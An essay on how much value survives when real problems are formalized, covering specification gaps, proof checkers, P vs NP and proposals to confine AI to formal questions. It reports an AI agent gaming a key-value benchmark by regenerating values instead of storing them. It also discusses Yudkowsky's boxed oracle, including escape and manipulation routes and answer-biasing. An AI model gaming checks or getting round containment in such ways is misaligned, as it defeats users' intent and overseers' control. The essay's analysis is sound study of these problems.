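# How much real-world value survives when problems are turned into formal questions

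## What a closed formal question is and where value can be lost

A closed formal question is written in a formal language. A solver, which may be a program, a person or an AI system, can answer it from the text alone, and a fixed procedure can check the answer. Examples include a conjecture typed into a proof checker and a request for the shortest route through a fixed table of distances. Most problems people have do not start in that form. Someone has to translate them, and the translation may keep nearly everything people wanted or very little of it.

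Jackson and Zave (1995) work through a small translation of this kind in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. A zoo wants a computer to control the turnstile at its gate. The zoo would say that nobody should get in without paying, and that anybody who has paid should be able to go in.

Roughly stated, the formal version has five kinds of event: Coin (a valid coin goes into the slot), Push (a visitor moves the barrier to its halfway position), Enter (a visitor pushes the barrier fully home), and the signals Lock and Unlock, which the computer sends. Push and Enter alternate, starting with Push. No Push can happen while the lock is on. At least 750 milliseconds pass between a Push and the Enter that follows it, and at least 10 between that Enter and the next Push. The task is to find a rule for sending Lock and Unlock such that Enter events never outnumber Coin events and the lock comes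 off within 250 milliseconds whenever a coin is in credit.

A solver can answer this without knowing anything about zoos. The computer cannot detect Enter events, but it can detect pushes, and every entry needs a push first. So it is enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. The computer does this by locking the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last coin.

The formal version leaves out several things. Enter means pushing the barrier home, so a visitor who climbs over it performs no Enter event, and the formula stays true even though the zoo loses the fare. The promise to paying visitors is also weaker. Jackson and Zave point out that other people in the queue or a police cordon could keep a paying visitor out, so the computer can guarantee only that it will not itself block the visitor. The reason for charging is missing altogether, so free entry cannot be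 an answer to the formal question. Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement is really about a turnstile, or about the profitability of the zoo or of the company that owns it, in which case the developers might properly recommend free entry or the sale of the land.

Some terms make these losses easier to discuss. The intent is what the people concerned want to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification is the formal text of the question. It has two parts: the requirements, which lay down what counts as a good answer, and the environment model, which lays down how the relevant part of the world is assumed to behave. In the zoo's case the last sentence of the formal version holds the requirements, and the alternation and the timings belong to the environment model. World context is everything about people, institutions and physical things that the text does not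 state, including the height of the barrier and the agility of teenagers. (Jackson and Zave use "specification" more narrowly, for the computer's behaviour at its connection with the turnstile. In the wider usage that behaviour is the answer, not part of the question.)

### Theorems, searches and scores

The same turnstile can lead to different forms of question. One is a theorem question, such as whether a given control rule, together with the facts about the barrier, keeps the number of entries at or below the number of coins. The answer is yes or no, and the evidence is a proof or a counterexample. Another is a search for an object with a checkable property, such as a control rule that keeps entries within that limit. A third is a maximization, where every candidate is assigned a number and the goal is to find the candidate with the highest number.

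Jackson and Zave's example could also become a maximization problem. They observe that the computer should wait a little before locking, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. An engineer could score control rules by how few Lock signals they produce over a recorded day of arrivals. That count would be a proxy score, a computable number that stands in for the outcome people care about, in this case a gate that works smoothly. A rule's score is easy to check, but checking that no other rule scores better may be very hard, and in practice many users do without that check.

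The form of the question affects how much damage a flaw in its text can do. If a search admits a few bad objects among many good ones, the solver may well return a good one. But in a maximization where bad objects score higher than good ones, a strong enough solver will return a bad one.

### Three gaps

This has happened in automated software design. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, so the program stored only the starting number instead of the values and regenerated each value when a test read it.

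The Berkeley group defines the requirement gap as the difference between the stated requirements and the intent behind them, and the model gap as the difference between the environment model and the real world. The key-value store had both. The researchers admit that they had not thought to write down that a store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark used predictable values, while real values are arbitrary. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other. A more realistic benchmark, for example, would still have left the storage requirement unwritten.

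Requirement gaps have several ordinary causes. A requirement can be incomplete, as when "put and get values" doesn't specify whether the values should survive a crash. It can also be ambiguous, since "prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to the networking team and another to billing. Requirements can also conflict with each other, or go out of date as products and regulations change.

For small programs, one can define the requirement gap exactly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats both the user's intent and the formula as sets of input-output pairs. A formula is sound if it admits only pairs the user intends, and complete if it admits all of them. The gap is zero when the two sets are equal. One example asks for the last position at which a list's entry is smaller than the entry before it, or −1 if there is no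 such position. A language model wrote this as a formula 30 times. The most common result, which appeared 8 times, accepted every right answer but also accepted −1 for lists that do have such a position. The correct formula appeared 5 times. A faulty program that returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 satisfies the most common formula, though the right answer is 1 (counting from zero). Dai and colleagues note that no program can compare the two sets automatically, because only the user knows what the user intends.

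The third gap, the evaluation gap, occurs when the checker fails to catch an answer that breaks the stated requirements within the model. Tests leave this gap open because they cover only some cases. A sound proof closes it by covering every case the environment model allows, provided the proof checker works correctly.

The proof stops there because it connects the answer with a text, and neither the intent nor the world is a text. Krentsel and colleagues stress that intent has no authoritative record. Any attempt to write it down produces more requirements, which may again differ from what people want. Likewise, a fuller description of the world is just a larger environment model, and no deduction inside the model can show that nothing important lies outside it. They conclude that in an open and changing world people can narrow these two gaps but cannot, in general, certify them closed.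 This seems right, but a gap that nobody can certify closed may still be too small to matter, and only evidence from practice can show how large it is in a given field.

### The knowledge a closed question has to carry

Requirements engineering, the study of how to decide what a software system should do, had most of this structure about thirty years earlier. Its standard statement comes from Zave and Jackson's "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), which, in Zave's own description, explains precisely how requirements, specifications and domain knowledge are related. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation in one line. With M for the environment model, where Jackson has E, it reads:

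M, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. S describes how the machine behaves at its interface with the world. M is the set of facts that hold whatever the machine does. ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from M and S together, and Jackson adds that it must follow "with no further knowledge of the environment". Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach the relation to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023).

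Jackson's example of a lift shows how much the result depends on M. A rising car is required to stop at the floor. The machine switches the motor off when the floor's sensor comes on, a rule that doesn't mention the car's position. The environment model supplies two facts: the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises a further 8 inches once the motor is off. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the machinery let the car coast for 10 inches instead, the deduction from the model would still be valid, but the car would stop 1.75 inches above the floor.

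So a closed question about a lift has to contain the two distances. Without them, a solver cannot tell which rule stops the car at the floor unless it learns about lifts from somewhere else, and then the question would not be closed. One could instead give the solver only S and ask for a program that satisfies it. Programmers often work this way, and Jackson regards it as the main use of a specification. But someone must already have used the distances to derive S. In both cases, people put in the domain knowledge before the solver starts, and the answer will not reflect any fact that nobody thought to include.

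Some of these facts are more dependable than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, which uses an automatic handbrake as its running example, separates properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that might fail (nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees) and from expectations about people (a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator). The controller cannot observe that a driver wants to set off, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a parked car might roll away even if the controller were proved to release the brake exactly when its rule requires. A handbrake specification would hardly mention the air conditioner.

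An Airbus A320's landing at Warsaw in September 1993 depended on a similar substitution. The aircraft was designed to deploy its ground spoilers (wing panels that help it brake) and engine reversers only on the ground, which its automatic systems inferred from measurements. The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears. The spoilers needed either that or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both sides. According to the official accident report (University of Bielefeld transcription, 1996), the right gear touched the runway 770 metres past its threshold and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. For those nine seconds the systems treated the aircraft as airborne, so the spoilers and reversers started to work only after the left gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.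 A fast touchdown, a tailwind and water on the runway also used up stopping distance, so the "on ground" conditions were not the sole cause.

### An adder, with and without a clock

All three gaps close for some questions. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers x and y between 0 and 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256, the remainder when their sum is divided by 256. For inputs 200 and 100, the correct output is 44.

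Suppose this property is all that anyone wants from the circuit. The requirements can then state the intent exactly, and the environment model can contain the whole relevant world, which consists of 65,536 pairs of inputs and the rules of Boolean logic. A proof, or a test of every pair, closes the evaluation gap, so no value is lost. The supposition fails for a bookkeeper who adds 200 to 100, because she needs 300 and the circuit returns 44.

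Suppose the user also cares about timing. Signals take time to pass through a circuit, and in the simplest design the sum 255 + 1 sends a carry through all eight positions. The requirements now need a deadline, and the environment model needs the delay of each gate, which varies with manufacture, voltage and temperature. If any of these delays is wrong, the model gap reopens. A limit on average power consumption can also reopen it. A circuit draws power as its wires switch, so the limit means little without a description of the inputs the adder will meet in use, and the real workload may differ from that description. If the chip has to tolerate heat, someone must decide what range of temperatures the user needs, which is a matter of intent, and then model the packaging and cooling. An engineer can write each of these extensions as a closed formal question, but the figures in them come from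 measurement, and the original proof about sums doesn't show whether those figures are right.

### The surviving share

The surviving share is the benefit people get from using the formal answer, divided by the benefit they would get if someone fully solved the original problem. For the adder with its single property, the share is one. The share can also be negative, as it would have been for anyone who stored real data in the fast key-value store.

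The share can seldom be measured exactly, partly because it depends on how the original problem is defined. Suppose the zoo loses $1,000 a week to visitors who do not pay, and the new turnstile controller recovers $900 of it. The share is 0.9 if the original problem was unpaid entry, but 0.045 if it was a weekly deficit of $20,000. Jackson and Zave would have the developers settle, in writing, which events the requirement is about. That is sound engineering, but it chooses the version of the problem nearest to the machine, and a share calculated against that version will tend to look high.

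The other difficulties remain even after everyone agrees on the problem. Nobody can observe a world in which the problem has been fully solved. Intent is partly tacit, and it changes as people see results. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a manager who realizes that large refunds need human approval only after an AI agent has paid out the first one. People also patch formal answers as they use them, so some of the benefit comes from their fixes. In practice, the evidence is mostly partial, such as how many accepted answers fail the next, more realistic test.

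Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, care about how much value survives because one proposal for using a very capable AI safely is to confine it to closed formal questions. This rules out every use that depends on unstated context about the world, so it is worthwhile only if the remaining answers are useful. Gaps between the formal question and what people intend also affect safety, because a stronger optimizer is better at finding answers that pass the checker but defeat the intent.

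## The case that formal questions carry most of the technical value

Some researchers expect answers to formal questions to be very useful. They argue that in many technical problems, finding a good answer is hard but recognizing one is fairly easy. If people can write a program that recognizes a good answer, a strong enough solver can find one without knowing anything else about the world. On this view, a field like chip design loses little when its problems become formal questions, because engineers already know how to tell a good layout from a bad one.

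### Programming by stating the test

The oldest version of this argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems need. In *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem*, Fortnow (2009) illustrates the field's central idea with a teacher who wants to seat 40 students at a round table so that no two neighbours are incompatible. Anyone can check a proposed seating by looking up 40 pairs. Finding one that works is much harder, because there are about 10⁴⁶ possible seatings and nobody knows a method that is fast for every class.

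NP is the set of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For an input of n symbols, the check takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. P is the set of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. If P = NP, every problem with a fast way to check solutions also has a fast way to find them. The seating problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

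Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) calls the world in which P = NP "Algorithmica" and describes how people would program there. They would write a test V(x, y) that accepts when y is a good output for the input x, rather than instructions for computing y. The compiler would turn the question "is there a y that V(x, y) accepts?" into an instance of an NP-complete problem and run the fast algorithm on it. Even if that algorithm only answers yes or no, the computer can recover y bit by bit. It checks whether some acceptable y begins with 0, fixes the first bit accordingly, then repeats this for each later bit. To minimize some measure of y, it adds the condition that the measure is at most k and lowers k until the answer is no. Impagliazzo expects that chip designers, for example, would get exactly optimal layouts "once a criterion for optimality was given".

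The method would work even for some questions whose answers look hard to check. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest circuit that computes a given function. Checking a candidate circuit on every input may take exponential time. But a single input is enough to show that a circuit is wrong, and in Algorithmica a computer could quickly find such an input or establish that there is none. That search can then serve as the test in a second search, over circuits. Impagliazzo points out that this might not work in a world where NP problems are easy only on average, because the smallest circuits could be the unusual cases on which the algorithms fail.

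Fortnow describes what people would gain if P equaled NP: optimal transport schedules, less waste in manufacturing, near-perfect vision and translation, better forecasts of weather and earthquakes, and proofs of theorems whenever a proof of reasonable length exists, say under 100 pages. Public-key cryptography would become impossible, but he thinks the gains would make the internet "look like a footnote in history". Like Impagliazzo, he assumes the algorithms would be fast in practice. P could also equal NP through an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be too slow to use.

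These gains depend on different tests. For theorems the test is exact, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the statement it is given. For a rail timetable, a computer can check that no two trains need the same track at once and can add up the waiting times, but someone has to supply the passenger numbers and decide how much a shorter wait is worth. For learning and forecasting, the test is agreement with past data. Fortnow's recipe, based on Occam's razor, is to find the smallest program consistent with the data. He had already amended it in the comments on an earlier version, Computational Complexity's *What if P = NP?* (2004), after a reader objected that no algorithm can find the smallest program in general. The amended recipe looks for the smallest program with a limited running time, or the smallest circuit, which a fast algorithm for NP could find.

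However, no test on the old records can settle whether the smallest circuit that fits last year's weather also predicts next year's, because that depends on the weather itself. Similarly, Impagliazzo writes that a computer could learn to parse English from examples, provided that people parse it by some simple algorithm. So P = NP would make all of these searches fast, but it would not provide the passenger numbers or a reason to trust the smallest circuit. Both writers assume that someone has already written the test or, for learning, collected the right examples.

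### Most of the benefits without P = NP

Nobody has settled whether P = NP, and AI results from autumn 2026 point in different directions. In October, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic NP-complete problem takes exponential time, and released the argument and a version written for a proof checker. A disproof would force researchers to revisit some of the limits they had assumed on solving hard problems quickly, but according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), it would neither establish that P = NP nor give a practical shortcut for every difficult problem. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s, according to *I've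 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

The practical argument may not depend on P = NP. Fortnow believes that people increasingly live in what he calls Optiland, where computers solve the NP problems that arise in practice while cryptography stays secure. In Computational Complexity's *rethinking hueristica* (2024), he notes that none of Impagliazzo's possible worlds describes this well, because real problems seem to be easier than average-case theory suggests and nobody can yet explain why mathematically. One commenter on the post was less convinced, arguing that solvers often fail in practice and people tend not to publish the failures.

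Evidence that AI can solve hard theorem questions has grown quickly. In June 2026, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there was still "a huge chasm" between the combinatorial conjectures AI was then settling and the Millennium Prize problems. Three months later, OpenAI solved one of the prize problems by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Fortnow also predicted that neither people nor machines will settle P versus NP in his lifetime, and that problem remains open.

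The argument assumes strong solvers, and at least in mathematics that assumption is therefore no longer in doubt. It is still unclear how many valuable problems outside mathematics have a test as good as a proof checker.

### A model that studies only science and engineering

Alignment researchers also have safety reasons to like formal problems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computations, to make sure that it does not think about anything outside those subjects, especially human beings. A model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour should be much less able to deceive people.

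Hubinger compares proposals in this paper and doesn't endorse STEM AI. He judges each proposal partly on training competitiveness, which is whether a team that is ahead in AI could use the method without losing its lead. For STEM AI, he thinks this depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. The mathematical results of 2026 are encouraging, but they came from companies that train their models on huge amounts of human text, so they are weak evidence about a model trained only on STEM problems.

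Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger considers this one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI, since restricting it to technical problems could "massively limit the applicability" of the system. But he also thinks that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding or developing nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. He concludes that if someone wants AI mainly for these benefits, STEM AI might be a perfectly acceptable substitute.

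STEM AI would be a poor choice for someone who wants the first advanced AI to help align the second. Hubinger argues that, unlike the other ten proposals, it cannot do alignment work, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. The technology it produced might also make dangerous AI easier to build. He suggests that developers could reduce this risk by focusing on applications such as whole-brain emulation, but he is unsure whether this is possible or would help.

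STEM AI is also less restrictive than limiting a model to closed formal questions. A model that learned chemistry in training could answer a question about a molecule even if the question explained no chemistry. A solver for closed questions would need the relevant chemistry included in the question, so the gains Hubinger expects from STEM AI may not carry over. He also doesn't specify who would turn a disease into an abstract problem. Whoever did so would have to know a good deal about patients, even if the model did not.

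### Proofs from an untrusted source

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their case on how easy proofs are to check. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. But a verifier for the proof language MetaMath takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. The verifier's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and even a hostile superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, so people could accept a proof from an AI system they distrust.

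The two researchers want AI systems to produce proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. This takes four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code intended to meet it.
4. Prove that the code does meet it.

In 2023 machine learning was already better than people at the first step for many tasks, and Tegmark and Omohundro considered the last two steps the really hard ones. They expected AI to manage these soon, partly because it could break proofs into pieces. If a proof of 40 binary symbols splits into two independent halves, the solver must search about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. They were right about the trend. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that by September 2026 people could let AI write Lean,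 a widely used proof language. Anthropic had just completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which "hardly caused a stir".

Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the second step, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. They concede that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalize, and propose starting with problems they consider very well specified: secure computers, blockchains, privacy protocols and critical infrastructure. They write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

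A specification that admits only users with valid credentials is easy to write, but it would not stop a thief with a stolen password. It would still be very valuable, because it would rule out every break-in that exploits a software flaw, and AI is getting better at finding such flaws. So a large share of the real-world value could survive in computer security, though not nearly all of it. There is less reason for optimism about another of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, a biochemical design system that must prove its designs are safe for humans. The proof would need an environment model of the human body. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize the general difficulty, and their list of research challenges includes bounding the errors that arise when a formal model approximates a physical system.

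### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, by the LessWrong contributor Logan Zoellner, suggests how far formal questions might reach. Zoellner imagines an oracle that takes a problem stated about as rigorously as one in a Mathematical Olympiad, formalizes it, proves it and summarizes the proof for people. The oracle can also find an object with a stated property. The table sorts his 20 proposed uses by whether people could state them formally today. The sorting is rough, and some items could move up a row if people agreed on a definition.

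| Formal statement today? | Uses, with Zoellner's numbering |
|---|---|
| Yes, and it is close to the goal | Encryption that resists quantum computers (1); winning $6 million for alignment causes, presumably from the Millennium Prizes (4); the Collatz conjecture (14) |
| Yes, after someone supplies data or chooses a measurable stand-in | An image generator that never reproduces its training images (7); a network that predicts one person's recorded actions (8); whether the Chinchilla rules for training language models are optimal (10); a short program that outputs recorded static, as a test of whether the universe is deterministic (13); the best AI chip (17); the trading rule with the best past returns (19); the shortest program that outputs the list, as a source of a 21st item (20) |
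| No, for lack of an agreed definition or of a formal model of people or physics | Programs with limited physical effects (2); alignment as judged by simulated humans (3); the many-worlds hypothesis (5); free will (6); the existence of God (9); the natural abstraction hypothesis (11); a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot (12); a million years of thought by an emulated brain (15); organizations free of conflicts between managers and owners (16); an AI that reliably makes diamonds (18) |

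Three items have good formal statements, seven depend on data or a stand-in, and ten have no adequate statement. Some of the stand-ins are poor. The trading rule with the best past returns simply lists the stock that rose most on each past date, so it is worthless for future trades. There is also no reason to expect the shortest program that outputs 20 items to produce a good 21st. The image generator is more promising, since a reasonable measure of similarity between pictures would capture much of what people want.

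Even the first row has complications. A proof that an encryption scheme resists every efficient attack would also prove that P ≠ NP. Zoellner wanted the encryption to hide messages from future AI systems, and one commenter asked why an AI that can upload brains would not just read the other participant's memory.

Most commenters objected to the oracle's first step. One pointed out that a theorem prover normally receives a statement that is already formal, so Zoellner was assuming a much more capable system. Another thought that only a strongly superhuman general intelligence could formalize some of the items, and doubted that any physically possible system could formalize others. A third said that people had worked for years on a formal statement of the diamond problem, and that an AI able to find one would be more than a theorem prover.

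Zoellner replied that he had written the list to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help alignment at all, rather than to propose practical uses. He estimated that only two or three of the uses would be practical with systems built before the singularity (the point at which AI progress runs far beyond human control or prediction). He guessed that most would be feasible with a superintelligent theorem prover confined to a box.

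The commenters conflated two translations, one from a wish to an Olympiad-style problem and one from that problem to a formal statement. AI systems have become much better at the second, so that part of the oracle looks less fanciful than it did. But Zoellner leaves the first to the person asking, and nobody has defined "harmless" with the precision of an Olympiad problem.

### Why checkable work might come first

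More recently, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This would happen through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the rewards. A quick and reliable checker can reward millions of attempts, so each training step gives the model a lot of information.

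Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for AI: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well, made progress on problems of this type. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

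People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Reading someone's code for errors is tedious, but with a thorough set of tests a computer can check it at once. This strengthens the case for formal questions, since a field with few good tests today might have many after some investment. Wei acknowledges that this has limits. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

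Part of Wei's evidence is weak. He notes that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the solved ones are a selected group and can't show how much valuable work is like them. The first and fourth properties, agreement on what counts as good and a checker that tracks it closely, are also the hardest to secure outside mathematics. When a task has both, the requirement gap is already small. Wei's law applies after somebody has achieved this, and he does not estimate how often anyone can.

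In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) applies similar reasoning to formal verification, the use of machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets its specification. Until recently this was too expensive for most software. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code. For most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of such a proof. Kleppmann predicts that AI will write the proofs cheaply, making verification an ordinary part of software engineering. The AI's mistakes along the way do not matter, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

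Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will then be to define the specification correctly, which still takes expertise and careful thought, but he counts this as progress because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. This is a good argument about saving labour, but it is less reassuring about errors because easier proofs do not narrow the requirement gap. He expects AI agents to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and considers the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk", though he offers no figures for it. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* was more worried, arguing that people who do not know Lean cannot tell what they have formalized, and that a wrong definition can invalidate everything that follows from it.

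## The case that framing the question is most of the work, and the view that it depends on the problem

Wei, Kleppmann and the other optimists assume that somebody has already written a test. Sceptics think that writing it is most of the work, so a machine that only answers formal questions would leave the hard part to people. On a third view, the sceptics are right about some problems but not others, depending on a few features of the problem.

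### A box that can only say "provable"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a well-known version of the sceptical view in *Safe but useless*. He compares safety restrictions on an AI to foam rubber wrapped around the blades of scissors. Scissors sharp enough to cut paper can also do some damage, and the foam makes them safe but stops them cutting paper. They might still cut clay, but that justifies the foam only if someone can name a very useful thing to do by cutting clay.

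His clay-cutter is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its designers have restricted its output to reporting that a given theorem follows from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard starting point for most of mathematics. He reaches this design through an imagined conversation in which Alice keeps adding restrictions and Bob keeps objecting.

Alice first suggests an AI that only answers questions, called an oracle. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether its developers can give it that goal and no other, which is hard to formalize. He adds that an oracle would be less useful than an AI that acts in the world, which might build technology to protect people from other superintelligent systems. An oracle could provide that protection only by telling people how to build an AI that acts, and then they would have the dangerous system anyway. Bob thinks making the AI just 0.01%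 safer would not justify the lost usefulness.

To make the AI safer, Alice seals its computer in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for the answers. Bob suspects that the AI could shape the radio waves through the currents in its circuits. She then runs it inside three layers of simulation and hides the facts about its hardware, but Bob points out that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. She tells it nothing about people, but it might infer a good deal about them from its own code. She limits each answer to a few bits and fixes the time of each reply so that the timing carries no message. Under these limits, the best question she can think of is which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob would not trust the reply, because an AI with the wrong goals could pick the policy that helps some future hostile AI.

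Alice's last design needs no trust. People choose the theorem in advance, the AI writes a proof, and a verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, after which thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says that it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. When she says that the box could take mathematics further than people would get in 200 years, he grants that some fields would be decades ahead, but says his own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. MIRI's researchers almost never had an exact theorem without knowing whether it followed from the axioms, and when they did, the uncertainty lasted about seven days. Most of their work was thinking up the theorems. Alice then proposes that the box suggest theorems too, such as the outline of an AI that can safely build its own successor. Bob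 objects that an untrusted system could hide a trap in the outline.

Bob's estimate is about labour, so it depends on the fraction of a field's time spent settling theorems it has already stated. A box that settles them instantly shortens the work by that fraction. A month saved in ten years means that the fraction was below 1%. It was far larger for the seL4 kernel, whose proof took 20 person-years.

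This assumes that people would go on working as before. A researcher who could get an answer within a minute might try fifty definitions in a week and drop those that do not imply what they should, so a fast prover would also help people find the right theorems. How much it would help a field like MIRI's is a guess, but so is the figure of a week or month, which is based on one participant's experience of one small field.

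Asking many questions also gets around much of the limit of one bit per question. With Impagliazzo's bit-by-bit method, an engineer could recover an acceptable million-bit chip layout from about a million yes-or-no answers. But as Yudkowsky notes, the system can withhold a proof it could give. If some acceptable layouts begin with 0 and others with 1, it could use this to influence which layout the engineer gets. Repeated questions therefore restore much of the box's usefulness, but also some of the influence that Alice had removed.

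The disagreement is partly about the standard for judging value. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone knows how to save the world with provability answers. If that is the original problem, almost none of its value survives even in a much better chip. Hubinger would count a cure for a major illness as a large benefit, whatever it does about other AI systems. Zoellner listed uses for provers in response to a different claim, that they would not help alignment at all. Bob's week or month counts against that claim because it is slightly more than nothing.

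### What has followed from the Riemann hypothesis

Alice's example is now a real case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checkers. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that the checks also covered whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

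The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected density. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) the standard estimate of it, roughly the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π,

where the π on the right is the ordinary constant. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* (2026), an unsigned fact check, gives the figures for one million. There are 78,498 primes up to that point, the estimate is off by 130, and the formula allows an error of about 550.

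Many people wondered what the proof meant for encryption, because the RSA system relies on large primes. Sophie Schmieg's short answer, in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), is "nothing at all". A program that makes RSA keys draws random numbers until it finds primes. The number of draws it needs follows from the prime number theorem, which Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. Near x, about one number in ln x is prime, which is about one in 710 for numbers of 1,024 bits. The Riemann hypothesis gives a tighter error bound on such counts, but the program does not need one. An attacker would need a fast way to factor large numbers to break RSA, and the hypothesis does not provide one.

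Testing whether a number is prime comes closer to a practical consequence. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test that is always right if a generalized form of the hypothesis holds. IANS (2026) reports that Alpöge's work also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is the form the test needs, so the test is now guaranteed to be right. But few programmers have a reason to change what they use. For a number n of 1,024 bits, the guaranteed version may have to run a check for every whole number up to 2(ln n)², or about a million checks, while a randomized version with 40 checks lets a composite number through less than once in 10²⁴ attempts. Since 2002, mathematicians have also had a fast test that needs no unproved hypothesis.

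The clearest effects are within mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points to hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", which now hold without the "if". Yates does not expect the proof to produce a magical new technology, but compares it to understanding the structure of the atom before nuclear power existed. According to plusbeauxjours, the Clay Mathematics Institute pays its $1 million prize only after the proof has been published in a refereed outlet and at least two more years have passed.

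Two weeks after the announcement, Bob's doubts about the practical value of this answer look right, but the Riemann hypothesis was a case that favored him. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and anyone who needed it could already rely on it, so a "yes" changed few decisions. A fairer test would be a question whose answer people cannot guess, such as which of a trillion possible layouts has the shortest wiring. Two weeks is also too short a time for people to find applications for a deep theorem.

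Williams quotes Yudkowsky, who reacted more to the solver than to the theorem. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium.

Mathematicians had hoped to learn more from a proof than that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In Alice's design the proof never leaves the box, so no new idea in it could reach anyone. Alpöge's proof is public, but people still cannot read it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to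 have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who largely trusts the computer's verdict but does not yet understand the proof.

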